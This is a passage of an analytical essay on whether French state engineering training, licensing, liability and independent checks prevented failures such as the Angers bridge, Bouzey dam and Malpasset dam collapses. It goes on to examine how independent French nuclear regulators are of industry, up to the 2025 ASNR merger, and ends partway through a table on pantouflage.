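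That left private inspectors applying norms the state had not written. In 1908 the state resolved this by recognising the "Approved Regulations of Science and Technical Practice". A standing committee on boiler norms, made up mostly of engineers, could now revise the rules as technology changed. The state still required inspection, but private bodies carried it out and largely decided what it involved.

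The state probably withdrew mostly because industrial engineers knew more about boilers than its officials did. They worked with boilers every day and could show where the official formulas went wrong. The case of electricity supports this explanation. Because the technology was unfamiliar, the state was willing from the start to back the safety rules of the electrical engineers' association, which issued its rules for high-voltage installations in 1895. Money may have mattered too, since the owners paid for their own inspectors. The associations' campaign for control of their field also contributed. Lundgreen gives no accident figures showing whether the associations' inspectors did better than the civil servants.

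Engineers' rules could also favour the industries that employed them. In 1876 the technical committee of the German railway administrations demanded strict public control of steel quality, based on tensile strength. Steel producers and the ironworks engineers' association called this too rigid and proposed other tests. The government helped the two sides compromise only after it had taken over the railways and begun running its own testing laboratories. It could then assess the technical arguments without relying on either side. Lundgreen suspects that a closer study of boiler safety would reveal similar conflicts.

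### What each safeguard can miss

| Safeguard | When it acts | Why those involved take care | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| French ten-year liability and insurance | After damage appears | Builders pay for defects, directly or through premiums | Failures after ten years and harm to third parties |
| French technical control | During design and construction | The controller shares the liability | Anything outside the spot checks |
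| German structural check | Mainly before and during construction | The engineer can lose the approval to check | Small structures and errors common to the profession |
| Prussian boiler associations | During inspections | Owners wanted to avoid an explosion | Costly improvements that owners did not want |

Liability leaves the builder free to decide how to prevent a defect, so it suits dangers that no inspector has thought of. But it works through money, so it is weak when the loss is far larger than the builder or insurer can pay. The same limit applies to the checkers, whom Bavaria requires to carry insurance of at least €500,000 for personal injury and at least €500,000 for other losses. Those minimums would cover only a fraction of the cost of a large collapse.

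It can also be unclear whether a danger makes a building unfit for use before it has hurt anyone. In a case before the Cour de cassation (2022), flat owners complained of unconnected vents and a missing layer under the roof, which an expert considered a risk to health and safety. The lower court had noted that the risk had not materialised within ten years of handover. The owners argued that a defect which appeared in that time and endangered people made the building unfit for use, even if it had not yet caused harm.

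A second engineer can find a mistake in the calculations before it is built. Whether that engineer reports it depends partly on who assigns the checking. A building authority has no reason to prefer a lenient Prüfingenieur, whereas a developer in a hurry may look for a lenient controller or checking expert. Rules against taking the client's instructions help, but the client can still choose someone else for the next building.

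The boiler owners had a better reason to want honest inspections than many developers do, because an explosion would wreck their own factory, while a developer may have sold the flats long before a wall cracks. The factory workers had the most to lose because they were closest to the boiler, but Lundgreen mentions no place for them in the associations or on the committee that wrote the norms.

A Prüfingenieur can also share the designer's mistakes, as reviewers in the French corps could. An inspector who applies a faulty standard will pass an unsafe boiler. French law at least entitles the owner to compensation in such a case, because liability under article 1792 does not require negligence.

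## Did state training prevent engineering failures?

France had serious engineering failures despite state training. It is unclear whether state training made them rarer than licensing would have, because there appears to be no sound comparison of failure rates between the two systems.

Such a comparison would have to count the structures that stood as well as those that fell, and compare structures of the same type. *Dams, the French Expertise* (French Committee on Dams and Reservoirs, 2022) reports that concrete dams make up 52% of large dams in France but only 19% in the rest of the world. *Cinquantenaire de la rupture des fondations et du barrage de Malpasset (Var)* (Duffaut, 2009) notes that most large dams that fail are earth or rock embankments. France could therefore have a lower failure rate than the United States because of the types of dams it builds, regardless of who designs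 them.

The comparison would also need each designer's qualifications, which failure records may leave out. For example, the Bridge Owners' Forum database entry *Cable suspension bridge near Angers (Maine River)* gives the cause of the collapse and the number of deaths but nothing about the designers' training.

The dates are also a problem, because three of the four French failures described below happened before American licensing began in 1907. Licensing has not prevented all failures either. The dams at Baldwin Hills in California (1963) and Teton in Idaho (1976) failed after every state had a licensing law, though this alone does not show that licensed engineers designed them.

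Individual cases can still show what kind of mistake state training failed to prevent. Some engineers fail because they don't know what their colleagues know, and licensing examinations are meant to identify them. Others fail because the accepted method is wrong, even though they apply it competently.

### Navier's bridge at the Invalides

Claude-Louis Navier had the best training the French state could offer. He studied at Polytechnique and the Ponts school, became an engineer of the corps in 1807, and taught mechanics at the school from 1819. Picon (1988), in *Navier and the Introduction of Suspension Bridges in France*, regards Navier's 1821 paper on elastic solids as the foundation of the study of the strength of materials. Louis Becquey, the director general of the Ponts et Chaussées, wanted advice on suspension bridges and sent Navier to Britain in 1821 and again in 1823.

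In his 1823 report, Navier recommended the new bridges and proposed a different way to design them. Earlier builders started from proportions, such as a pier width that was a fraction of the arch's diameter, and adjusted them to suit the site. Navier instead calculated the forces and set limits that the builder must not exceed. The chains, for instance, had to be thick enough to withstand three times the greatest stress they would carry.

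A chain with an evenly spread load hangs in a curve close to a parabola. In modern notation, it pulls horizontally on its supports with a force of *wL*²/8*d*, where *w* is the load per metre, *L* the span and *d* the sag in the middle. Navier found that passing carriages disturb a bridge less if it is long and heavy and its chains hang in a shallow curve. But a smaller sag increases the pull, so steadying a bridge this way puts more strain on its anchorages and the ground around them.

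Navier applied the theory to a bridge over the Seine opposite the Invalides in Paris. Its 170-metre span would be almost as long as the longest of the time, which Thomas Telford was building over the Menai Straits in Wales. The deck alone weighed almost 600 tonnes. The Ponts authorities approved the design in 1823, and a private company took the contract the following year.

In 1826 the foundations moved slightly. On the night of 6 September, when the chains were already in place, a water pipe burst and flooded the site, and the builders had to take the chains down. Picon thinks they could have repaired all the damage. But the city council disliked the look of Navier's Egyptian columns in front of the Invalides and cancelled the bridge. Picon mentions no deaths or formal inquiry. Since the bridge never opened, nobody found out whether Navier's theory would have worked under traffic.

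The press called Navier incompetent, while the corps defended him. The engineer Marc Brunel complained that Navier had ignored the expansion of the metal and made the structure too heavy. Both complaints are about Navier's judgement rather than his mathematics, which was excellent.

Critics could also compare Navier's bridge with a successful one. In 1825 the Seguin brothers, entrepreneurs from Annonay in the Ardèche, had completed France's first suspension bridge, over the Rhône at Tournon. They used iron wire cables instead of chains, and they had visited the main ironworks in Burgundy to learn what industry could make. Navier knew their work and included their strength tests in his own report. The Seguins' success shows that people outside the corps could build a major bridge, but the Tournon and Invalides bridges differed in design and site, and Navier's also had bad luck.

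The corps used Navier's report to develop standards for suspension bridges, many of which private firms would build, and it introduced tests to check that new bridges met those standards. The government also settled a dispute over materials in favour of wire cables. Cables were cheaper than chains, and officials judged them safer, although engineers knew that they rusted more easily.

### The bridge at Angers

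France built about 400 suspension bridges between 1830 and the 1850s. One crossed the river Maine at Angers with a span of 102 metres. Its designers were Théodore Bordillon and Joseph Chaley, a former army medical officer who had built the world's longest suspension bridge, at Fribourg in Switzerland. Chaley had no background as a corps engineer, but the bridge used a method based on the work of Louis Vicat, who was a corps engineer.

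In this method, builders split the ends of the cables into strands underground and sealed them in lime mortar to keep out water. Parisian Fields' *The Mystery of the Missing Suspension Bridges of Paris*, a blog article that draws on the historian Tom Peters, says that this had been the approved and almost universal practice in France since 1831. But the mortar did not always stick to the wires, so water got in and rusted them, and nobody could inspect the wires through the mortar.

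On 16 April 1850 a battalion of infantry crossed the bridge in a violent storm. The wind rocked the deck, the soldiers moved from side to side to keep their balance, and the cables gave way at an anchorage. Charles Duban, a corporal who survived, blamed the lieutenant-colonel for not making the men break step. *Angers*, a history from the Musée du Génie, the city's museum of military engineering, states that the order may have been given but not understood in the storm. Structurae, an engineering database, states that the soldiers were not in step, but the Bridge Owners' Forum entry attributes the collapse to the vibrations of a marching army.

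Accounts also disagree about the number of deaths.

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| The Spectator, 20 April 1850 | Probably nearly 300 |
| Musée du Génie | 222 or 226 soldiers and 2 toll staff |
| Structurae | 226 soldiers |
| Picon | 266 |
| Bridge Owners' Forum | 200 |

The best estimate is 224 to 228 deaths, including the two toll staff. The Spectator's figure came from the first days, when many soldiers were still missing. Picon's 266 is probably a mistake for 226, and 200 looks like a round number. *La construction des ponts sur la Loire et la Maine*, from the Archives départementales de Maine-et-Loire, says only that more than 200 people died. Counting the victims' names on the memorial column in the city's eastern cemetery could settle the number of soldiers.

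The commission of inquiry blamed a combination of the storm, the soldiers' movements and the rusted cables. It also concluded that the rust came from "a structural fault in the system itself", and warned that the same thing would probably happen wherever builders had used the method. A trial in 1851 did not clearly establish who was responsible. The engineers escaped blame because the bridge met its specification and had passed its load tests.

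The authorities then had to inspect every bridge with sealed anchorages. In November 1850 engineers recommended tests on two suspension bridges in Paris, and the city had replaced both by about 1863. Later designers left the cables uncovered so that inspectors could examine them at any time, and army regulations more explicitly required troops to break step before a bridge. Parisian Fields describes an official ban on new suspension bridges until 1870, but a reader points out in a comment that France built several in the 1850s and 1860s. Picon says only that French engineers almost abandoned suspension bridges after another one collapsed at La Roche-Bernard in Brittany in 1852.

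Argument about the causes continued after the inquiry. In 1957 the Bulletin du P.C.M., the journal of the Ponts and Mines engineers' association, published an article on the "true causes" of the collapse.

### The Bouzey dam

The Bouzey dam, near Épinal in eastern France, stored water for the Canal de l'Est. It was a gravity dam, meaning that its own weight held back the water. It was 22.7 metres high and 525 metres long, according to *130th Anniversary of the Bouzey Dam Failure* (Sajedi, 2025).

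Engineers began designing the Bouzey Dam in 1876. Smith (1994), in *The Failure of the Bouzey Dam in 1895*, found no source that names the designer, so his training is unknown, although the Ponts corps normally worked on state canals. In 1880 the minister of public works let the canal's engineers raise the dam by about two metres. The corps's general council, which could only advise, did not approve, because it doubted that the canal needed so much water yet.

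#### Why the line of thrust matters

At any level in a gravity dam, the weight of the masonry above and the sideways push of the water combine into a single slanting thrust. If the thrust passes through the middle of the wall, it compresses the masonry evenly. As the water rises, the thrust moves towards the downstream face, which takes more of the load, while the upstream face takes less.

Let *b* be the thickness of the wall at that level, *W* the weight above it for each metre of the dam's length, and *e* the distance from the centre of the wall to the thrust. If the stress changes evenly from one face to the other, then the vertical stress is:

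- (*W*/*b*)(1 + 6*e*/*b*) at the downstream face
- (*W*/*b*)(1 − 6*e*/*b*) at the upstream face

When *e* reaches *b*/6, the stress at the upstream face falls to zero. Beyond that point the stress is negative, meaning the thrust pulls the masonry apart. The middle-third rule therefore requires the thrust to stay within *b*/6 of the wall's centre on either side.

French engineers knew that a thrust outside the middle third caused tension. But in 1853 J.A.T. de Sazilly, who published the first modern theory of dam design in the *Annales des ponts et chaussées*, advised designers to ignore any strength the mortar had in tension. Émile Delocre, who designed the influential Furens dam, repeated this advice. In their view, a crack at the upstream face did not matter as long as the rest of the wall could carry the load. But in 1872, four years before work on Bouzey's design began, the Scottish engineer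 W.J.M. Rankine insisted that designers should allow no tension anywhere in a dam.

#### How the wall broke

At Bouzey the weak point was about ten metres below the water surface, where the wall was 5.3 metres thick. The middle third ended about 1.8 metres from the downstream face, but Smith's stresses imply that the thrust passed only about 1.1 metres from it. The failure then developed in stages, with stresses in kilograms per square centimetre:

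| Stage | Intact thickness | Upstream edge of intact part | Downstream face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir full, no crack | 5.3 m | Tension of 1.4 | Compression of about 5 |
| Crack opens | 3.3 m | Zero | Compression of 5.9 |
| Water enters the crack | 3.3 m | Tension of 3.8 | Higher compression |

Good masonry might have withstood the initial tension, but the mortar at Bouzey bonded poorly with the stone, and a crack extended two metres into the wall. Sazilly and Delocre would have accepted even the cracked wall, because the uncracked part could easily bear the compression.

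Their theory did not account for the pressure of water in the crack. At that depth, water presses with about one kilogram of force per square centimetre, and inside a horizontal crack it pushes upwards, an effect called uplift. Uplift cancelled part of the dam's weight and, because it acted near the upstream face, also helped tip the wall over. Tension rose to more than twice its original level, the crack grew, and more water entered. Smith thinks the wall began to overturn and the last of the masonry then sheared off. Sajedi also attributes the collapse to horizontal cracks and uplift.

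Smith points out that a widened crest increases this danger near the top of a dam, because it adds weight on the downstream side. Designers tended to worry about the base, where the water pressure is highest. Bouzey was also a fairly low dam, which may have made its designer complacent.

#### The warnings

The Bouzey dam showed plenty of signs of trouble before it failed. It leaked as soon as the reservoir began to fill, and in December 1882 two cracks appeared, which the engineers blamed on cold weather. On 14 March 1884 a section 135 metres long slid forward by up to 35 centimetres. Instead of emptying the reservoir, the operators let the water rise another 20 centimetres and kept the dam in use for more than eighteen months while 232 litres a second poured through the cracks. Smith doubts that engineers made this decision and suspects that the canal's need for water took priority.

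After the operators drained the reservoir in 1885, engineers found that the rock under the dam was broken and full of water. They spent four years investigating, discussing and repairing the damage. They sealed the upstream base, installed drains, and built a massive support against the downstream foot to stop the dam from sliding again, but did nothing to strengthen the upper half. One proposal was for a row of tall buttresses, like those on two older French dams, and Smith regards its rejection as a missed chance to save the dam.

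Neither the original calculations nor those for the repair included tension at the upstream face. The repeated omission is stronger evidence of a shared error than the first design alone, because the engineers who planned the repair had years to study a dam that had already moved. They also had the example of the Habra dam in Algeria, then under French rule, which had failed in 1881 by what Smith considers the same mechanism. Smith found no sign that anyone discussing Bouzey took notice of it.

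The engineers began refilling the reservoir in November 1889. In 1893 they stopped measuring the dam's movement precisely and sighted along pegs by eye instead. On 27 April 1895, about the top ten metres of a 180-metre stretch broke off, entirely above the repairs. The flood drowned 85 people.

#### The reform of 1897

French engineers conducted the official inquiry, and a special commission of the Ponts corps published a report in 1895. The experts disagreed about how the dam failed. Two of the tribunal's three experts believed that the wall had sheared, and the engineer Maurice Lévy supported them. Lévy also gave a clear account of uplift in 1895. Smith accepts that shearing probably completed the failure, but argues that tension and uplift started it.

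A ministerial circular of June 1897 told designers to allow for uplift by treating masonry as lighter than it was. It also required them to use the engineer Bouvier's method of calculation, which the designer of Bouzey had apparently used. This method calculated the stress on a sloping surface at right angles to the thrust. It gave a higher, more realistic figure for compression at the downstream face, but no figure for the upstream face, where Bouzey had cracked. The circular therefore corrected the neglect of uplift but required a method that could hide the problem at the upstream face.

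### The Malpasset dam

Engineers applied the lesson about uplift to gravity dams but not to arch dams. An arch dam curves upstream and transfers most of the water's force to the rock on either side, so it can be much thinner than a gravity dam. Because a thin dam rests on a small area of rock, designers assumed uplift beneath it was negligible.

André Coyne was France's leading designer of arch dams. He held the rank of inspector general, lectured on dams at the Ponts school, and had been president of the International Commission on Large Dams. In the early 1950s his private consultancy designed a dam at Malpasset, above the town of Fréjus on the Mediterranean coast. It was 222 metres long at the top, and its thickness tapered from nine metres to one and a half.

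#### A state client without enough expertise

The local authority, the department of the Var, owned the dam, and the Génie rural, a state corps of agricultural engineers, managed the project for it. Duffaut and Larouzée (2019), in *Geology, Engineering and Humanities*, found that no outside body supervised the two. Pierre Duffaut's father headed the dams department at the public works ministry and served on the first commission of inquiry.

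The original plan was for a gravity dam. Coyne moved the site about 200 metres downstream and changed the design to an arch, which cost less. The geologist on the project, Georges Corroy, knew the region but had never worked on dams, and he agreed to the move by letter without another survey. Corroy had recommended further investigation because the rock was uneven, but the project spent only 8 million of the 27 million francs set aside for geology. Inflation was reducing the value of the budget, which probably encouraged everyone to start building quickly.

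Corroy later told the court that Coyne had "the soul of a geologist" and that he had left decisions about deeper investigation to Coyne. Coyne's reputation may therefore have made a second opinion less likely. When a local newspaper published alarming predictions in 1957, the mayor of Fréjus replied by listing Coyne's rank and achievements.

The Génie rural repeatedly asked for a proper plan to monitor the dam, and waited years for one. Surveyors took no measurements before the reservoir began to fill, so later readings had no baseline. Results from July 1959 showed that the dam was beginning to turn slightly towards the left bank. They reached the owner only in November, then went to the prefect, the state's representative in the department, for filing, though nobody at the prefecture could interpret them.

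Heavy rain then filled the reservoir for the first time. On 30 November the Génie rural asked to open the bottom valve, but the Ponts et Chaussées refused because the water would have damaged a motorway bridge under construction downstream. Duffaut and Larouzée note that the Ponts corps was more prestigious, so its opinion carried more weight. Engineers from both services agreed to open the valve at about six in the evening on 2 December. The valve could release only about a third of the peak inflow. The dam burst about three hours later, and the flood killed 423 people.

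#### What happened in the rock

An undiscovered fault ran about fifteen metres below the foundation. Together with the natural layers of the rock, it formed a loose wedge under the left side of the dam. Most investigators came to accept the following explanation:

1. The thrust of the dam squeezed the rock beneath it and closed its tiny cracks, which made the rock far less permeable.
2. Water seeping from the reservoir could no longer pass through, and its pressure built up against this underground barrier.
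3. The pressure pushed the wedge upwards along the fault, so the left side of the arch lost its support.
4. The arch leaned instead on a concrete block at its left end. The block slid about two metres, and the dam burst.

Laboratory tests after the disaster support the first step. Pressure could make samples from Malpasset more than a hundred times less permeable, but it changed the permeability of the other rocks tested by a factor of no more than ten or twenty. The Malpasset rock also deformed more easily than rock from any other site in the comparison, and was about a tenth as stiff as rock from many of them.

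#### Eighteen experts

The ministers appointed one commission of six engineers, and the court at Draguignan appointed two more panels of six. The court's first panel thought the danger of uplift had been clear since Bouzey, and held the Génie rural responsible. The second panel replied that nobody knew rock behaved this way when Coyne designed the dam, and that the standards of the time did not require the missing tests.

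Coyne accepted full responsibility but died a few months after the disaster. At the trial in October 1964, fourteen of the eighteen experts concluded that nobody could have foreseen the failure. The court acquitted the two remaining defendants, an engineer of the Génie rural and the director of the surveying company. In 1967 the Cour de cassation found no fault in the design or construction and no breach of professional rules.

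The trial also revealed a gap in what French engineers had learned. According to Duffaut, only the youngest expert, Jean Biarez, described water pressure inside rock in correct scientific terms. Biarez explained he had learned the concept after his training so he could teach it.

The verdict on the design is easier to defend than the verdict on the organisation. Duffaut doubts that the drilling of the time would have found the fault, or that engineers would have worried about it if it had. But taking measurements before filling a reservoir, and making sure that someone could read them, did not require a new theory of rock. Duffaut and Larouzée list 21 human failures and classify 16 as results of choices that people could have made differently. Such lists are easier to draw up after a disaster, and Duffaut and Larouzée do not dispute the court's legal conclusions.

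A decree of 13 June 1966 created a permanent technical committee for dams, which had authority no matter which ministry was in charge. Three ministers each appointed two of its eight members and jointly chose two independent experts, one of them a geologist. The committee reviewed each dam project and then followed its construction and operation. Engineers also began putting drains under arch dams to relieve the water pressure, and the study of rock mechanics grew quickly.

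### Bad Reichenhall

Germany's best-known recent case is the ice rink in Bad Reichenhall, Bavaria, whose roof collapsed under snow in January 2006, killing fifteen people. If a Prüfingenieur (checking engineer) had checked the roof's structural calculations, the collapse would show that such checks can fail; otherwise, it would show that the authorities failed to use one. Without firm evidence of whether the calculations were checked, the case cannot count for or against checking engineers.

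### What a licence would have caught

| French failure | Designer | Who approved or checked the work | Who knew of the danger beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalides, 1826 | Navier, a Ponts engineer and professor | The Ponts authorities | No clear warning on record |
| Angers, 1850 | Chaley, a former army medical officer, and Bordillon | Officials, through a specification and load tests | Engineers knew that cables rusted |
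| Bouzey, 1895 | Unknown | The minister, against the general council's advice on height | Rankine had warned against tension |
| Malpasset, 1959 | Coyne, an inspector general | No outside body | Corroy had asked for more surveys |

Navier and Coyne would almost certainly have passed a licensing examination, since they taught the subjects it would have covered. Chaley had less formal schooling, but he had built a record-breaking bridge, and at Angers he followed the approved method, which an examiner in the 1830s would probably have marked as correct. A licence that required a state diploma might even have excluded the Seguin brothers, who built a successful bridge.

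The Bouzey dam is the best case for a licence. Rankine had published the middle-third rule by 1872, so an examiner could have asked about it. But French examiners would probably have come from the same corps that taught Sazilly's theory, and they might have failed a candidate for being too cautious. A licensed engineer's seal on the drawings would have helped more clearly, because it would have recorded who designed the dam, which historians still cannot say. An engineer whose name was on the drawings might also have objected when the operators kept the reservoir full after the dam had moved.

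Licensing could have helped at Malpasset by regulating the people around the designer. If geologists had had to vouch for their competence in the subject, as Wyoming engineers do, the geologist Corroy might have insisted on help from someone who knew dams. But a licence would not have obliged the department to pay for surveys or the Ponts engineers to open the valve.

None of this shows that individual incompetence was rare in France. Historians study these failures partly because they were surprising, and they seldom write about a badly designed wall by an unknown engineer. Four famous cases cannot show whether state training prevented many failures of that kind.

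They do support the worry that when designers and reviewers come from a single school, a mistake in its method can pass every check. The sealed anchorages were a mistake of this kind, and they were used in bridges all over the country, including some by designers from outside the corps.

The argument is strongest for Bouzey, because Rankine, who was outside the corps, understood the danger that its engineers missed twice. The evidence from Angers is mixed, because French engineers had discussed rust openly and still chose cables. The argument fits Malpasset least well, since no school anywhere seems to have taught how the rock there would behave under load.

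Engineers in different countries also shared errors. Smith writes that engineers in Europe and America based their dams on Sazilly's and Delocre's ideas for half a century, so separate schools and licensing boards would not necessarily have protected anyone. A close-knit corps can also reject good ideas. Duffaut mentions that the Ponts engineers thought poorly of the Zola dam, an early arch dam that went into service near Aix-en-Provence in 1854, although arch dams later had an excellent safety record.

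Centralisation helped the state correct an error widely once it came to light. After Angers, the state could order inspections of every bridge with the same hidden anchorages, and after Malpasset it could put all dams under one committee. But an incomplete correction could spread just as widely, as the circular of 1897 shows.

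## How independent are state engineers of the industries they oversee?

After the Bouzey dam on a state canal failed, French state engineers ran the official inquiry. Defenders of the corps could say that the engineers could be trusted with this because they had nothing to gain from protecting a builder. The state paid them the same salary whoever won the contract. Their grade was secure, so a company they had annoyed could not end their careers. They also had the standing to refuse a company director. Downey and Lucena describe engineering graduates who make it into the state administration as having the highest-ranked occupation in France.

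The engineers also believed that they served the public. *French engineers and social thought, 18–20th centuries* (Picon, 2007) traces this belief to the eighteenth century, when Ponts engineers began to compare themselves to judges who decided which projects would be most useful to the community. Earlier engineers had simply followed the king's orders. Picon's *The engineer as judge* adds that engineering and political economy became connected late in that century, which let engineers present themselves as impartial judges of the public interest. This is good evidence of how the engineers saw themselves, but they could still have been biased even if they sincerely believed they were impartial.

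The state was one source of bias because it both built roads and canals and decided whether they were safe, so an engineer who stopped a project might be stopping his own ministry's work. At Malpasset, the Ponts engineers kept the dam's valve shut to protect a motorway bridge. Officials can evidently put a project first even when they don't stand to gain personally.

Schooling was another possible source of bias, because corps engineers and the heads of large French companies often came from the same few schools. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *La Noblesse d'État* (1989) that these schools made the advantages of well-off families look like merit and gave future leaders of government and business a shared outlook. The political scientist Ezra Suleiman argued in *Elites in French Society* (1978) that the grands corps helped their members reach top posts elsewhere, including in industry.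 If they are right, an inspector may find a director's reasoning persuasive because he learned to reason the same way, and he may also hope to have a job like the director's one day. We can't tell from either argument how often inspectors let companies off.

Picon finds that state engineers and engineers in private firms, who far outnumbered them by about 1900, held strikingly similar views about society. Both groups tended to deny that social conflict could be useful. An engineer with that outlook might easily treat a clash between a company and the public as a technical problem with one right answer.

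### Judgement or rules

In the nineteenth century, French engineers came under pressure to replace their judgement of a project's economic value with rules that anyone could apply. The historian Theodore Porter examines their response in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and, according to a review by Hagendijk, attributes their success to their position as a professional elite firmly integrated into the centralised state.

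In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) defines an elite as the people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest. On this view, a profession that has to follow fixed numerical rules is usually weak, because outsiders do not trust its judgement.

Porter's main contrast is with the US Army Corps of Engineers. From 1936 the law allowed a flood-control project only if the Corps found that its benefits exceeded its costs. Electricity companies and railways opposed many of the projects and sent representatives to congressional hearings to attack the Corps's figures. Rival agencies did the same. When the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California, each calculated the benefits by its own method, and they got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the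 Bureau, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. Officials eventually concluded that all agencies needed to use the same methods, and brought in economists to apply them.

The American engineers were initially no more independent than the French. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and seldom looked closely at its calculations. But once opponents forced the Corps to explain its methods, outsiders could check them. The French engineers' discretion protected them from companies and politicians and let them handle unusual cases sensibly, but it also made it hard for outsiders to tell whether they were using it well.

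### One corps throughout the nuclear industry

Nuclear power was a severe test of this system because the French state developed the reactors, inspected them and owned the company that ran them. The Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the atomic energy commission, led the early research, and Électricité de France (EDF), the national electricity company, operated the power stations. Picon credits the Mines corps with launching the nuclear programme in the decade after the Fifth Republic began in 1958, and notes that the French people were never consulted on it. *The Strengths and Benefits of Professional Identity in the Work of French State Engineers*, a synopsis on the website Theories About Engineering, cites the researcher Grubler's view that a small elite from the Mines and Ponts corps coordinated the programme.

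Members of the Mines corps held senior posts in both the nuclear industry and the bodies that regulated it. André Giraud ran the CEA from 1970 and became industry minister in 1978, which put him in charge of the service that inspected reactors. Rémy Carle built reactors for the CEA before becoming a senior executive at EDF. André-Claude Lacoste took over the government's nuclear safety service in 1993 and later became the first president of the independent regulator.

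These institutions shared a corps but did not agree about everything. Hecht's *Political Designs* compares two early reactors and finds that engineers and managers built their own political aims into each design, so the reactors came to represent different visions of the French state. Rivalry between the CEA and EDF probably gave each some reason to look for faults in the other's work. But it did little to help people who doubted the whole programme, since both organisations wanted nuclear power.

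Safety review of France's nuclear installations began inside the CEA, which created a commission for the purpose in 1960. *En quête d'archives* (Mangeon and Bouchain, 2024) identifies this commission as the common ancestor of the later regulator and the later expert institute. The commission's methods are still in use. The operator submits a safety report, and experts question the operator about it in what the French call a "technical dialogue".

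France set up a national system of nuclear safety oversight in the 1970s, after a reactor core partly melted at EDF's Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux power station in 1969. According to *Les cahiers Histoire de l'ASN #1*, a history from the present regulator, ASNR, an inspection service opened within the industry ministry in 1973, and an expert institute, the IPSN, opened within the CEA in 1976. The ministry that promoted the industry therefore also inspected it, with advice from an institute that was part of the organisation that had developed the reactors.

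France kept the experts in the CEA because the best ones already worked there. Retired CEA staff, in an account on the site Energethique, contrast this with the United States, which had split its Atomic Energy Commission into one body for development and another for regulation. They also recall that the experts' reports were sometimes highly critical of EDF's plants, but that the public never saw them. The retired staff have an interest in defending their former employer, but their account is plausible because EDF was a separate organisation and the experts did not depend on it for their jobs. Because the reports were secret, the public had to take the experts' independence on trust.

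France has a long tradition of codified rules, but Mangeon and Pallez (2017), in *Réguler les risques nucléaires par la souplesse*, find that nuclear power long seemed to be an exception. The state regulated nuclear risks flexibly between 1960 and 1985, and by the early 1980s official bodies had produced only a few guides, technical orders and ministerial guidelines. This fits Porter's argument that unwritten knowledge works best in close-knit groups. Experts could judge each reactor on its own features, but outsiders had few written requirements against which to check those judgments.

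### Separating the regulator from the industry

The Chernobyl accident in 1986 strengthened the case for a regulator more open and more independent of the industry, but the changes took twenty years.

| Year | Body | Work | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | CEA safety commission | Review of nuclear installations | Inside the CEA |
| 1973 | SCSIN | Inspection | Inside the industry ministry |
| 1976 | IPSN | Expert assessment | Inside the CEA |
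| 2002 | IRSN | Expert assessment and research | Public institute independent of the CEA |
| 2006 | ASN | Regulation and inspection | Independent authority |
| 2025 | ASNR | Regulation, inspection, expert assessment and research | Independent authority |

The IRSN combined the IPSN with the office that protected the public from radiation, according to the ASNR's history. A law of 13 June 2006 then turned the inspection service into the ASN, an authority outside the ministries. From then on, the IRSN assessed reactors and the ASN decided what to do about them, and neither belonged to the CEA or EDF.

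The government has kept the largest decisions for itself. ASNR's *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026) explains that ministers authorise new nuclear installations and issue the decrees for dismantling old ones, with proposals or opinions from the authority. A minister can also suspend an installation that poses serious risks, after asking the authority's opinion. The state is therefore still both an operator, through EDF, and the final judge of major projects, but ministers now receive advice from people they cannot simply order to change it.

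### The merger of 2025

On 1 January 2025 the ASN and nearly all of the IRSN merged into the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), under a law of 21 May 2024. The new authority brought together about 1,600 IRSN employees and 500 ASN officials. The CEA took over the IRSN's work on passive dosimetry, which uses badges to record workers' radiation doses. The CEA had done this work until 2002.

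Five commissioners run the ASNR for six-year terms. The President of the Republic appoints three of them, and the presidents of the two houses of Parliament appoint one each. The ASNR also has an ethics commission and a separate commission that imposes fines, so that the officials who investigate an operator do not also decide its punishment. These rules protect commissioners from dismissal by an unhappy minister better than officials in the industry ministry are protected, but they do not widen the group from which commissioners come. The first president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, is a Mines engineer who previously ran the national agency for radioactive waste, one of the bodies the ASNR oversees.

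Supporters presented the merger as a safety measure. One speaker in an Assemblée nationale committee said the law was more about preventing accidents than merging administrations and budgets. A 2023 report by Parliament's science and technology office treats expert assessment and decision-making as a continuum. The practical argument is that experts and decision-makers can share information and staff more easily in one organisation. France also plans to build new reactors, which will add to the work, and the office called human resources the central question. The law's full title refers to "the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry".

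That title helps explain the critics' suspicion. The trade union CGT argues in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* that those who decide how to handle a risk should not control those who assess it, and says this separation is recognised internationally. In *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France*, Lorino (2024) asks whether the reform is a step backwards for democracy, since decisions about major risks affect the life and health of much of the population. Members of Parliament were divided too. A committee report from the Assemblée nationale shows the article creating the ASNR as deleted from the bill, but the final law included it.

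The merger does not obviously breach the international rule on independence. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires an effective separation between the regulator and any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy, and the ASNR is still separate from both EDF and the CEA. The critics argue that the merger makes disagreements about safety less visible to outsiders. If the IRSN's experts thought a reactor needed a repair and the ASN did not, outsiders had a chance of finding out because the two were separate institutions. Managers at the ASNR can now settle such a disagreement before anyone outside hears of it. The union that makes this argument represents staff whose jobs the merger affected, but that does not make the argument wrong.

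The early reports are favourable, but most come from the authority itself. In March 2026 the ASNR said it was fully operational after its first year. Its director general reported a first strategy for dialogue with civil society, with detailed plans due to go to Parliament's science office that spring. In June, ASNR, HCTISN and ANCCLI's *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence* (2026) praised the lasting importance of the 2006 law. The HCTISN is a national committee on nuclear transparency and the ANCCLI represents local information committees, so their support counts for more than the ASNR's alone. But their praise for the law that made the regulator independent doesn't show that the merger has worked. A better test would compare expert opinions published before and after 2025, especially where the experts disagreed with the final decision.

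### Pantouflage

*Pantouflage* is a French civil servant's move to a company, often one in the field they oversaw. The word is related to the *pantoufle*, the sum that graduates of certain state schools must repay if they leave before completing their promised service. The most thorough recent account is *Les mobilités entre les secteurs public et privé* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court.

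| Corps or service | Members | Working in the private sector at the end of 2023 | Share | Moves to the private sector in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | 913 | 264 | 29% | 19 |
| Ponts, eaux et forêts | 2,790 | 339 | 12.1% | 27 |
| Armaments | 779 | 82 | 10.5% | 17, of which 8 were temporary placements |
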